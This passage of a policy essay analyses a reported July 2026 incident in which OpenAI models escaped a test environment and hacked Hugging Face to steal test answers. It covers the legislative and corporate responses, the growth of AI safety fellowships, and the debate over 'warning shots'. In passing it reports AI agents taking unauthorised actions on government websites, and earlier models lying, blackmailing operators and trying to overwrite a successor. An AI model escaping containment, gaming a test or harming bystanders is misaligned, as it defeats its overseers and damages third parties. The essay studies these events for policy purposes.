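| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for unintended harm to others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

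None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable shift. It also seems to have reduced Republican support. Obernolte, the Republican who helped write the original bill, was not a formal sponsor of the revised one, though Trahan was still talking to him. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy. Most of that act's provisions would take effect after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

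### July's effects and September's

The dates help to separate the incident from what came later.

| 2026 | Congress | States | Companies | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Kill switch bill, FRONTIER Act | Reporting laws probably do not apply | OpenAI admits responsibility and starts a review | White House monitors |
| August | Summer recess | California finishes work on its auditor bills | OpenAI announces a pause and new safety rules | No major new measure |
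| September | Republicans block fast-track attempts | California signs auditor laws, Florida seeks a court order | Slowdown pledges, second OpenAI pause | Trump's "hoax" post, then the accord |
| October to early December | Three stronger proposals, none passed | No comparable new law | OpenAI resumes training | FTC inquiry becomes public, first accord deadlines, Manchester Compact proposed |

The clearest effects of the July incident are OpenAI's August pause and its review of its models' behaviour. The company had never paused over safety before, and it named the attack as a reason. The link to the slowdown pledges is less clear, because they came seven weeks after OpenAI's admission but only days after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Anthropic had known about the Hugging Face attack for nearly a month when it said it did not need to pause. A separate event in September triggered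 OpenAI's second pause.

But some of the later triggers depended on the first. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its AI agents. Its September disclosure that agents had got into American and Australian government websites probably came from the same review. Without the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI might have found these cases later or not at all, and Congress would have had less reason for alarm in September. The incident may have had more influence by making companies look for other incidents than through anything officials did in July.

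Legislators cited both the warnings from AI company employees and the hacking. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that several new bipartisan efforts appeared in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. But when Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to ask for a vote on their bill, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites. Coxon had warned about what AI might become, while the hacking gave people who doubted such warnings an actual event to consider.

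The midterms also make it harder to attribute the December proposals to the incident. Democrats won control of Congress from January 2027, so members writing bills in December had good reason to ask for more than they had in July. Any law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The stronger proposals may therefore reflect what the next majority wants to negotiate over more than what the incident made possible.

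Polls have not established how much the incident changed public opinion. In December, *Transformer*, the newsletter Hashim and colleagues write for, published a poll that found voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. To measure the incident's effect, pollsters would have had to ask the same question before July and again in August, before Coxon resigned. The December result also reflects the resignations, the campaign and everything else people read about AI that autumn.

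### Did the incident open a window or sell the wrong fixes?

Most people who wanted AI rules saw the incident as a chance to get them. Covino and colleagues called it a clear warning shot and recommended that the government learn more about models that companies use only internally. CNAS wanted mandatory incident reports and more money for CAISI, the government's testing centre, and cited existing analyses that suggested a budget of $59 million to $100 million a year. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, was more cautious, and the following months fit his view best. He told Kahn and Forlini that the incident might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it came soon after Mythos and such incidents were accumulating.

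Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thought the excitement was pushing Congress towards the wrong rules. Klonick's essay, published eight days after OpenAI's admission, mainly criticises how the company told the story. OpenAI described models so capable and determined that they broke out and hacked a real business, which made its apology sound partly like an advertisement. Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its own power. The essay argues that OpenAI, which had weakened its own safeguards and run a test badly, was able to present this as evidence of how powerful its product was. It does not accuse OpenAI of staging the attack.

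On this view, a kill switch is meant for a machine that has grown too powerful, whereas the July incident was a case of an ordinary company cutting corners. Klonick would prefer incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain and test models, security standards for that testing, and liability when a model harms someone outside the company. These rules would make sense whether or not people believed that AI was about to escape human control. Klonick also warns that a poor choice would be hard to undo, like the cookie notices that remain on European websites years after people concluded that they achieve little.

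The record of the attack is good evidence for Klonick's case against the kill switch. According to Covino and colleagues, the models attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found no evidence of their escape until 18 or 19 July. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but apparently too late to stop the attack. A kill switch doesn't help a company that does not know its models are doing anything wrong. Better monitoring, or an outside check on the test before it began, would have had a much better chance of limiting the damage. The incident reporting in the Lieu and Moran bill would have been more relevant to this case than the kill switch the bill was named after.

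Klonick's choice between powerful models and careless companies is less convincing, because the July incident required both. A weaker model would probably have failed to break into Hugging Face however badly OpenAI ran the test. OpenAI then had more than two months to improve its controls before another model got online in September. The September incident could mean that the company was still careless, or that its models had become good at finding whatever gaps remained. Both explanations support much the same demand for outside inspection, but only the second gives a reason to slow the models' development.

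Congress has not so far rushed into a kill switch, as some feared it would. The measures that advanced (the accord, the California laws, and independent testing in FRONTIER and MONITOR) were mostly about auditing, which is on Klonick's list. SAFE adds liability for harm to third parties. Its possible limits on the growth of capabilities are the part that depends most on the fears Klonick distrusts. Those limits entered the debate after Amodei's essay and Coxon's resignation, not in the first days after the attack.

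Klonick worried that Congress would lock in a law that did too much of the wrong thing, while Hashim (2026) worried that it would pass one that did too little and then stop. In October, *Politico* had published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and feared that passing it would close the policy window and forestall stronger rules. By early December Congress had passed neither kind of law, and under Birkland's two-year test it had until July 2028.

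## Do AI safety training programmes grow through shocks?

Illinois's yearly audits, the White House accord and the December 2026 proposals in Congress all need people who can test an advanced AI model and judge whether its developer has it under control. There is no standard degree in this work, and many of the people who do it trained through short courses and fellowships, most of which started after 2020 and depend on donors. These programmes have grown quickly, but much of the growth did not coincide with the famous shocks.

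### From a first course to a job

Many newcomers begin with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact started in 2021 as reading groups at Cambridge, according to its *About us* page. It now runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Each course takes about 25 to 30 hours, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. That is enough time to learn the main arguments and decide whether to go further, but not to become a researcher. Donors have given BlueDot $71 million, some of which it passes on as grants to people changing careers.

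The next stage for technical people is a bootcamp, such as the five-week one ARENA runs in London for people who can already program. Participants build a small language model, examine what happens inside trained models, train models by rewarding good results, and write tests for what models can do. They spend the last week on a project. According to ARENA, the participants in mid-2026 thought they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the same material alone. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all.

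The next stage is mentored research, and MATS is the largest of the full-time programmes described here. Its fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks doing full-time research in Berkeley or London under a mentor from a company, a nonprofit or a government institute. MATS also covers housing and computing costs and arranges a stipend. It names its funders as Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. SPAR offers three months of part-time, remote mentored research. In policy, the research organisation GovAI had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowship in 2025.

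A doctorate takes several years and gives students more time to learn to choose their own research questions. Universities and public research funders pay for most doctoral places, in AI safety as in other sciences. Students often combine a doctorate with the shorter programmes, and eight of ARENA's 26 participants in mid-2026 were doctoral students.

The jobs are in AI companies, nonprofits and AI safety institutes. MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Some of them would have entered the field anyway. At ARENA, six of the 26 participants had safety jobs lined up before the course began. Eight had already worked or done research in AI safety, so adding up the programmes' enrolments would count many people two or three times.

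### The numbers before and after ChatGPT

MATS has the longest usable record. The application figures for summer 2022 and summer 2025 are approximate because they come from dividing the number of fellows by the acceptance rate. The table leaves out the summer 2024 and winter 2025–26 cohorts.

| MATS cohort | Applications | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 90 | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2022–23 | – | 58 | 17 |
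| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 20 |
| Winter 2024–25 | – | about 80 planned | – |
| Summer 2025 | about 2,300 | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 120 | 100 |

MATS places doubled between summer 2022 and summer 2023, but nearly all of that increase came in the winter cohort. MATS almost certainly chose most of those fellows before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because the programme began with six weeks online before two months in Berkeley, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*. Over the following year, when public alarm about AI was new and intense, MATS added five places.

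Applications rose roughly fivefold between the two summers. The figure of 461 comes from Longterm Wiki, not MATS's own report, and some of the rise must reflect the programme being better known after two cohorts. Still, this is the best sign in the record that ChatGPT brought people in. Funding was tight when these applicants arrived. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a major donor to AI safety, went bankrupt in the same month that ChatGPT was released. A year later, MATS lacked the funds to admit as many people as its mentors wanted. Cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour made room for about 18 more.

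The next large rise, from 429 applications to about 2,300, took roughly a year and a half and did not begin with a comparable shock. DeepSeek's model came out in January 2025, but most of the debate about it concerned how to build AI faster. The rise is also somewhat smaller than it looks, because in 2023 mentors set hard questions that MATS knew would discourage some people, whereas by 2025 applicants began with a general first stage. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of MATS's leaders, gives the summer 2025 acceptance rate as 4.3% of everyone who began an application but about 7% of those who completed every stage. This implies that around 1,400 people completed every stage, still more than three times the number of applications in 2023.

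BlueDot's figures are harder to use. Its timeline lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, then a running total of more than 10,000 by 2026. It has no separate figure for 2025, and it is not entirely clear whether the earlier numbers are for single years. If they are, enrolment grew faster in the second year after ChatGPT than in the first. Meanwhile, BlueDot had added new subjects and raised $5 million in 2024. It raised another $25 million in 2025, when it began running courses every month. An online course can add places within months of receiving new funding, so BlueDot's growth probably follows its fundraising more closely than the news.

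SPAR grew quickly with no obvious shock behind it. It offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and more than 80 that autumn, and it listed more than 130 for spring 2026. SPAR (2025) expected to take over 200 people in the autumn round. ARENA's applications rose by 54% between its winter and summer courses of 2026, from about 370 to 571. Applications for the summer course closed on 8 March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos and four months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The number of places on ARENA did not grow. ARENA 4.0 had 33 participants, and each of the next four rounds had between 26 and 29.

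### It is too early to measure July 2026

ERA (2026), which runs a research fellowship in Cambridge, cited the Hugging Face incident in its call for applicants as part of the case for training more researchers. The call closed on 13 September, a week after MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort, which starts in January. Neither programme seems to have published how many people applied.

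Even a large jump would be hard to interpret. MATS raised its stipend from $5,000 a month for the autumn 2026 cohort to $6,400 for winter 2027, which could attract people for reasons unrelated to the July incident. MATS (2026) had also announced a move to three cohorts a year before the incident, in a call that closed on 7 June. OpenAI's new fellowship for outside safety researchers started in September, but OpenAI (2026) had announced it on 6 April, the day before Mythos. Attributing every programme that opened after July to the incident would therefore include some that were already planned.

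Salaries and general interest in AI could explain the longer trend too. ARENA and MATS teach skills close to those that AI companies pay very well for, and a commenter on the MATS essay argued that many applicants want those well-paid jobs. If concern about safety were the main cause, applications to safety programmes should have grown faster than applications to ordinary machine learning degrees. No study seems to have compared the two.

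There also seems to be no yearly count of doctoral places in AI safety, partly because universities record these students under computer science or another department. Jobs are not much better documented. MATS estimated in its report on winter 2023–24 that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. A consistent yearly count of these researchers, starting before ChatGPT, would be better evidence of the effect of shocks than application figures are.

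### What governments mean by AI education

"AI education" can mean teaching everyone to use AI sensibly, teaching specialists to build it, or teaching specialists to test and control it. American politicians have mostly meant one of the first two.

The proposal closest to the National Defense Education Act of 1958 was meant to train people to build AI. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to study competition in AI, recommended a second such act. It would have paid for 25,000 undergraduate, 5,000 graduate and 500 doctoral scholarships in subjects such as computer science, mathematics and statistics. Recipients could have gone into safety research, but the commission's main worry was that China would overtake the United States.

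This proposal was modelled on the best-known past success and written twenty months before ChatGPT. Congress did not pass it even after ChatGPT, DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment" and Mythos, so a prepared plan and a shock were not enough. High salaries in computing may be part of the reason. In 1958 supporters could say that the country was not training enough scientists, whereas by 2023 large numbers of students were already choosing computing without much federal encouragement.

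President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025 was mainly about AI literacy. It set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for students, and told federal agencies to promote AI in schools, teacher training and apprenticeships. The order came three months after DeepSeek's release and used the language of international competition, so alarm over DeepSeek may have contributed to it. But an executive order cannot appropriate money, so agencies had to rely largely on existing grants. The LIFT AI Act, a House bill from 2025, would have the National Science Foundation support AI literacy lessons for schools.

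The frontier AI bills of 2026 would affect safety training more, mostly by creating jobs for people who can evaluate models. If any of them passed, somebody would have to find those evaluators quickly. A shock can reach training this way, through a law that increases employers' demand for particular skills, but this had not happened by early December.

Donors have paid for most of the short courses and fellowships in safety, and shocks have not yet brought them much public money. The line between safety training and teaching people to build AI is blurred. ARENA tries to select people who are likely to work on safety rather than general AI development, because its lessons are useful for both. Some critics think MATS has drifted into training people for general AI development. One commenter on the founders essay claimed that half the fellows finish the programme unable to explain why AI might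 threaten humanity's survival. The essay's author replied that this was wrong, but agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, and thought this was a good change. If the critics are right, part of the growth in the table is not growth in safety training.

### Why more applicants don't mean more places

Suppose a field has 100 mentors. Each takes three fellows a year, one fellow in six becomes a mentor after three years, and no mentor ever leaves. Then

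*mentors this year = mentors last year + one-sixth of the fellows from three years ago*

| Year | Mentors | Places for fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 150 | 450 |
| 5 | 200 | 600 |
| 6 | 250 | 750 |
| 7 | 325 | 975 |

Suppose a shock in year 1 raises applications from 900 to 9,000. The acceptance rate falls from one in three to one in thirty, but the number of places stays at 300 through year 3. The 150 extra places in year 4 would have appeared without the shock. In the long run, places grow by about 30% a year, or 23% if a tenth of the mentors leave each year. That would be good growth for most professions, but according to the founders essay, the leading AI companies were growing two- or threefold a year.

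If the shock attracted applicants so good that one in three became a mentor, long-run growth would rise to about 47% a year, but none of them would be mentoring before year 4. Giving each mentor a fourth fellow would immediately raise the number of places by a third, but when MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said that time spent on one more fellow would have come out of their own projects. In the streams that MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes, many mentors offer each fellow about an hour of meetings a week, and answer questions and comment on drafts between meetings.

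MATS has grown faster than the example allows. It went from seven mentors to 100 in four years because companies and universities already had researchers who could supervise someone but had not been asked. Some can also supervise far more than three fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports that Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has supervised about 60 so far. The example applies better once a programme has recruited most of these researchers and has to wait for new ones to gain experience.

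MATS had plenty of volunteer mentors, but it was also limited by the need to choose those who would supervise well and were working on something worthwhile, and then to pay for their fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and together wanted 223 fellows, while MATS expected to have room for about 80 fellows. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to mentor, twice as many as the programme used. MATS expected to accept only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, down from all of them in summer 2022.

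Experienced supervisors look scarcer at the next stage. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described plenty of talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them, even at organisations that had money. Employers therefore preferred people who needed little supervision. The interviews did not measure the number of vacancies, and most interviewees worked on the technical side. But if the interviewees are right, doubling the number of fellowships would partly just move the queue from fellowships to jobs. As a rough measure of the gap, the founders essay reports that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year and applications from prospective fellows even faster, while the number of researchers placed in the field was growing by only 25%.

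SPAR partly avoids the shortage by accepting less experienced supervisors. It looks for mentors with roughly the research experience of a late doctoral student or someone who has been through MATS, and lets them choose to give two to ten hours a week. In the example above, cutting the wait before a fellow can mentor from three years to one raises long-run growth from 30% to 50% a year. Schools took a similar risk with the PSSC physics course when they gave open-ended material to teachers who were unsure of the physics. Nobody appears to have compared outcomes for fellows under junior and senior mentors, which would be an obvious joint study for SPAR and MATS.

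### AI assistants

MATS used a language model to screen its summer 2026 applications and grade most of those that passed. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of the 2,203 applications reached the mentors, who ranked 189 people for 126 offers. Automated screening lets a programme handle a surge of applications after a shock, but it does not give mentors more time to supervise the people admitted.

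AI research assistants might also free some of a mentor's time. Fellows who can get help from them with broken code do not need to bring it to the weekly meeting, so a mentor might manage four or five fellows instead of three. However, the people MATS interviewed found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed, while junior engineers often accepted it and produced something that had to be rewritten. They expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out experiments to fall within two to five years. Judgement about which experiments are worth running would matter more, and fellows have mostly learned that by working with someone who has it.

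AI agents could also give mentors less reason to take fellows. Mentors give their time partly in return for help with their own research, and a busy researcher may not need a fellow if an agent can run the experiments faster. The field could then do more research each year while training fewer people to direct it. It is hard to say which effect will be larger. It would help if MATS reported how many fellows each mentor supervises and how many hours that takes, since a lighter load should appear in those figures first.

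### What a funding bust would do

After 1970, physics students who had trained for years found that the jobs had gone. The same could happen to AI safety fellows, but they are less exposed in one respect, because a three-month fellowship leaves less time for the job market to change and most of what they learn is useful elsewhere in the software industry. These transferable skills can also harm the field, because people who cannot find safety jobs may well help build the systems they had meant to make safer.

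The programmes are more fragile than university departments. They rely heavily on a few donors, and one foundation's change of mind could affect several stages of training in the same year. A funding cut would also reduce the number of places after the money returned. In the mentor example, suppose donors pay for only 100 fellows in year 1 instead of 300, and then restore full funding. Years 2 and 3 still have 300 places each. In year 4, only 17 new mentors arrive instead of 50, so there are 350 places instead of 450.

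## Can AI safety count on a warning shot that comes in time?

Many people in AI safety called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, yet nearly five months later Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Some of them expect a bigger incident to lead to legislation. That would work only if the incident came before any irreversible harm and people drew the right conclusion from it.

### Where the idea came from

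According to AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, the AI safety literature first used the term in Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The essay describes two ways people might lose control of AI without one dramatic moment. In one, AI systems get steadily better at improving what people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, while the things people actually care about get worse. In the other, many AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake, and a war or natural disaster sets off so many failures at once that people cannot regain control.

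Christiano thought people might not manage to respond until they had a clear warning shot. He also thought that if developers are good at fixing small failures, the medium-sized ones that would alarm everybody may never happen, a difficulty that later users of the term often leave out.

People now use "warning shot" in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, according to AISafety.info, it means any AI-caused event that inspires concern, even if someone stops the AI before it does harm. In the narrow sense, the event must be a disaster, such as one that kills many people. The July 2026 attack was a warning shot only in the broad sense.

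Both senses of "warning shot" are somewhat circular. If an event counts as a warning shot only when it makes people worry, then "a warning shot would make people worry" is true by definition and predicts nothing. Birkland's focusing events have the same problem. The claim worth testing is that some kind of incident we could describe in advance, such as an AI stealing money or shutting down a hospital, would lead governments to adopt rules that also protect against much worse incidents.

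### The case for expecting one

The hopeful argument starts from the idea that weaker AI systems will fail visibly before stronger ones can do anything irreversible. Crime is a rough comparison. Far more people steal from their employers than could overthrow a government, so the police have a lot of experience with thieves before anyone attempts a coup. By the same reasoning, AI assistants would embezzle money or threaten their users well before any AI could seize power.

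Early writers on AI safety often assumed that everything would seem fine until it was suddenly too late. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay from early 2026, argues that this assumption looks weaker now because AI abilities have proved uneven and progress may be more gradual than those writers expected. The Hugging Face attack supports that view. OpenAI's models were capable enough to break into another company, but no one has reported that they did anything irreversible.

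The other half of the argument is that society would respond. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a 2022 forum post, argues that Three Mile Island is a better comparison than COVID-19, which pessimists often cite because it killed millions of people without leading governments to prepare well for the next pandemic. A pandemic looks like a natural event, whereas people could blame an industry for the reactor accident. Nobody can say for certain that the accident killed anyone, but the post credits it with rules so costly that new American reactors stopped making economic sense. The post argues that if a well-known technology company's product killed millions, the public would hardly let the company carry on.

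The point about blame is plausible and fits the Exxon Valdez spill. Three Mile Island is a weaker precedent, because the accident helped a campaign against nuclear power that was already succeeding. The new rules also applied only to power stations, not to nuclear weapons. A similar response to an AI disaster might strictly limit commercial chatbots but exempt the armed forces.

Location also matters, because a country can largely protect itself from meltdowns by regulating its own reactors, but a dangerous AI system could come from anywhere. The post is less hopeful than its title. Its author highly doubts that a disaster on this scale would happen first, because an AI able to cause one could probably kill everybody.

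### People may learn the wrong lesson

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost every kind of thinking. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, argues that a superintelligence would not attempt a takeover so clumsy that people could stop it. A disaster that leaves people able to respond would therefore almost have to come from a much weaker system, and people might conclude that superintelligence was not the problem.

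If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger is bad people with AI, and that they need to quickly build systems that can stop pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. Both arguments would be hard to resist because they would be partly reasonable. Sputnik frightened Americans into building more rockets and training more engineers, and a frightening AI incident could likewise speed up the race that safety advocates want to slow down.

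One reply is that "much weaker than a superintelligence" covers a wide range of systems. A model could plan and carry out a serious attack on its own and still lose to a government determined to shut it down. The July attack was an early example. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explains that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. An AI that finds its own way to a goal and harms a bystander is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear than a terrorist with a chatbot is. Even so, the measures that got furthest in the following months were mostly about auditing.

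Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that a disaster can lead to a policy that has little to do with its cause, as when the September 11 attacks led to the invasion of Iraq. A small disaster caused by a weak AI might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in several governments were already prepared to push for one.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that governments fail to act on warnings is "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly to study them. Experts still disagree about whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, since few scientists do them and the benefits have been negligible. But as of August 2025, the research continued largely unrestricted around the world, although the United States seemed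 inclined to stop funding it.

This comparison is fair, but it is only one case, and governments already treat AI differently. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, at considerable cost to American companies, and it has done nothing on that scale about virus research. That makes indifference to AI less likely. However, the chip controls were meant to keep America ahead, so they are weak evidence that a frightened government would choose restraint.

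Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies could learn much from an accident. In 1967 a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line. They could also see how the pure-oxygen atmosphere had made the fire worse. AI developers cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to its cause in this way, and instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

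That is broadly right for the model itself, but the systems around a model are ordinary computer engineering. A real break-out gives engineers details they would struggle to invent, such as which barriers failed and in what order. OpenAI could bar internet access and tighten its security without fully understanding why its models had behaved as they did. Those measures should make another escape harder, but they do not reduce the next model's tendency to attempt one.

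### People may not realise that AI was involved

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that people may not recognize that AI caused a harm until the policy window has closed. In a cyberattack, the blackouts and ransom demands would come before any evidence of AI's role. If the deceptive emails were unusually convincing, investigators might suspect a skilled gang. By the time someone established that an AI had carried out much of the attack, the government might already have ordered power companies to improve their security and moved on. The origins of a disease are even harder to establish. Serious public debate about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory began long after the disease had started killing people.

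Attribution was quick in July 2026. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, notes that Hugging Face said in its first public statement, days before OpenAI identified its own models, that an autonomous AI agent had driven the intrusion from beginning to end.

But this was an unusually easy case. The victim was an AI company with the skills to recognise an AI attacker, and the developer had records and chose to admit responsibility. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota the same month, and at first nobody could confirm whether AI was involved. If attackers run an open model on their own computers, no AI company will have records to check.

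Leicht thinks near-misses will achieve little. If an AI agent tried to order a dangerous pathogen and the supplier became suspicious at the last moment, the incident might be a worrying example in a presentation, but it probably wouldn't make national headlines. This matters if progress in AI makes a large disaster steadily more likely without first causing a series of small ones. Safeguards could have that effect if they stop amateurs but a well-funded group finds a way around them, making the first successful attack a very large one. Christiano has a similar worry about fixing small failures.

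Leicht also worries that the first big incident will be about a side issue. A faked video of a senior official might cause a stock market panic, and Congress would respond with rules on faked videos. If the shock were a wave of job losses, politicians would consult unions and employers before AI safety researchers. Leicht expects the first shock to matter most, because politicians choose their positions then and are slow to abandon them.

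The record only partly supports this. ChatGPT did not prevent later shocks from causing alarm, since Mythos changed the White House's position more than three years later. But the argument for racing China, which DeepSeek had strengthened in early 2025, weakened the order that Trump signed after Mythos. An early shock seems to influence how politicians interpret later ones, though later ones can still change policy.

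### A severe disaster could leave governments less able to act

Even a very large incident might not lead to AI regulation. A severe pandemic would fill hospitals, divide the public and occupy the officials who might otherwise write AI rules. AI companies, whose staff can mostly work from home, might lose little time. They would also be helping to design vaccines, which would make it harder to argue for slowing them down. If a hostile country used AI to attack the electricity grid, the public would direct most of its anger at that country, and the armed forces would probably want more AI.

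Emergencies also let governments do things that would normally be impossible, which supports the hopeful view. In 2020 they closed borders and paid for vaccines that companies developed within a year. However, they used those powers against the virus, which fits the research on economic crises. If someone used AI to help design a pandemic, the most likely reforms would be to disease monitoring and the sale of synthetic DNA. These reforms might be excellent, but they would do nothing about an AI that its developer could not control.

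### Will people get used to AI incidents?

In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares listed earlier warnings that had little effect. One OpenAI model had hacked its way through a test, and a later version had lied and tried to overwrite its successor. Other models had tried to blackmail their operators in laboratory experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares described humanity's response as "more or less, a collective shrug", and predicted that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, it would not be news.

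Eleven months later OpenAI's models escaped, and the escape was widely reported. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, observed that something in AI policy seemed to be shifting, even though little about the attack was new. The most likely reason is that this attack had a victim. The earlier incidents had mostly happened in contrived experiments, which people could dismiss as role-play. Platformer was less impressed by the reaction and wrote that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

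People could still get used to such incidents later. The hundredth organisation to hear from OpenAI about its agents' unauthorised actions was always going to get less coverage than Hugging Face did. But a long series of minor incidents might gradually persuade people whom no single event would have convinced. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the incidents get worse. Pollsters could test this by asking the same questions after each one.

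A forecasting project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people sceptical about AI risk what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1%. Even a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage would have raised their estimate only to 0.25%. But someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still want strict rules after 100,000 deaths, so the small increase isn't strong evidence that warning shots fail. Some of the sceptics may have kept their estimates low because they expected the public to react strongly to such incidents.

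Loss of control might also happen too gradually for any incident to stand out. In *Q&A* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, say that companies and users often dismiss early signs in real products as "glitches". They propose defining five levels of severity in advance, with the fourth beginning when people may no longer be able to reverse what has happened. Such a scale would make it harder to excuse each incident as only slightly worse than the last, though officials could still argue about which level applied.

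### Could leaders act without a disaster?

Some campaigners argue that politicians would treat AI like the threat of war, and act before anything had gone wrong, if they came to believe that an AI that escaped human control could kill them too. These campaigners think oil spills and plane crashes are the wrong comparisons, because politicians' own lives are not in danger and they can wait for public anger before acting. The campaigners' main example is nuclear weapons. Governments understood how destructive an atomic bomb would be before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted nuclear disarmament.

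The history supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Leaders can act on a forecast. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, and the government eventually spent about $2 billion based on physicists' calculations. But leaders responded to the warning by building the bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first.

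Serious proposals for international control came only in 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The American plan would have created an international authority over nuclear materials, and the United States would have given up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two countries never agreed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. By the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads, even though every leader who ordered more could have died in a nuclear war.

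Governments did show restraint in some areas, often after a scare. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had been building for years, so the crisis was not the only cause. Still, the ban is a good counterexample to Leicht's claim that near-misses don't count.

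A vivid story may sometimes have some of the effect of a real event. In 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. It is hard to know how much the film contributed, since the treaty also depended on a new Soviet leader who wanted one.

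A country's nuclear weapons mainly threaten other countries, but an uncontrollable AI would also threaten the country that built it. This difference helps the campaigners, because a president who was sure that a system would escape control would gain nothing by building it first. It is hard to be sure, though, because AI experts disagree about whether advanced systems will escape control, whereas nobody doubted after 1945 that atomic bombs worked. Companies also expect to earn enormous sums from building these systems.

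Leaders may therefore act without a disaster. Prime Minister Burnham's November call for humans to keep control of AI is a small sign of this. But the nuclear record suggests that leaders' fear for their own lives is as likely to start a race as to stop one, unless they believe that winning would also kill them.

### An illustrative calculation

Multiplying some probabilities shows how these doubts combine. The numbers are made up for illustration and are not estimates. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance of a visible AI incident before any irreversible harm. If one happens, there is a 0.3 chance that a binding law follows, and a 0.5 chance that such a law fits the danger. Then

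*0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09*

Out of 100 imagined futures, 60 have a visible incident, 18 of those 60 also get a binding law, and in 9 of those 18 the law fits the danger. Someone who thinks each step is reasonably likely may be surprised that only 9 of the 100 futures include all three.

| | Starting point | Better response | Certain incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible incident in time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
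| Binding law follows | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Law fits the danger | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Raising the chance of a law to 0.5 and the chance that it fits to 0.8 gives 0.24, more than two and a half times the starting figure. Making an incident certain without improving the response gives only 0.15. With these numbers, advocates would gain more from improving the response than from a guaranteed incident.

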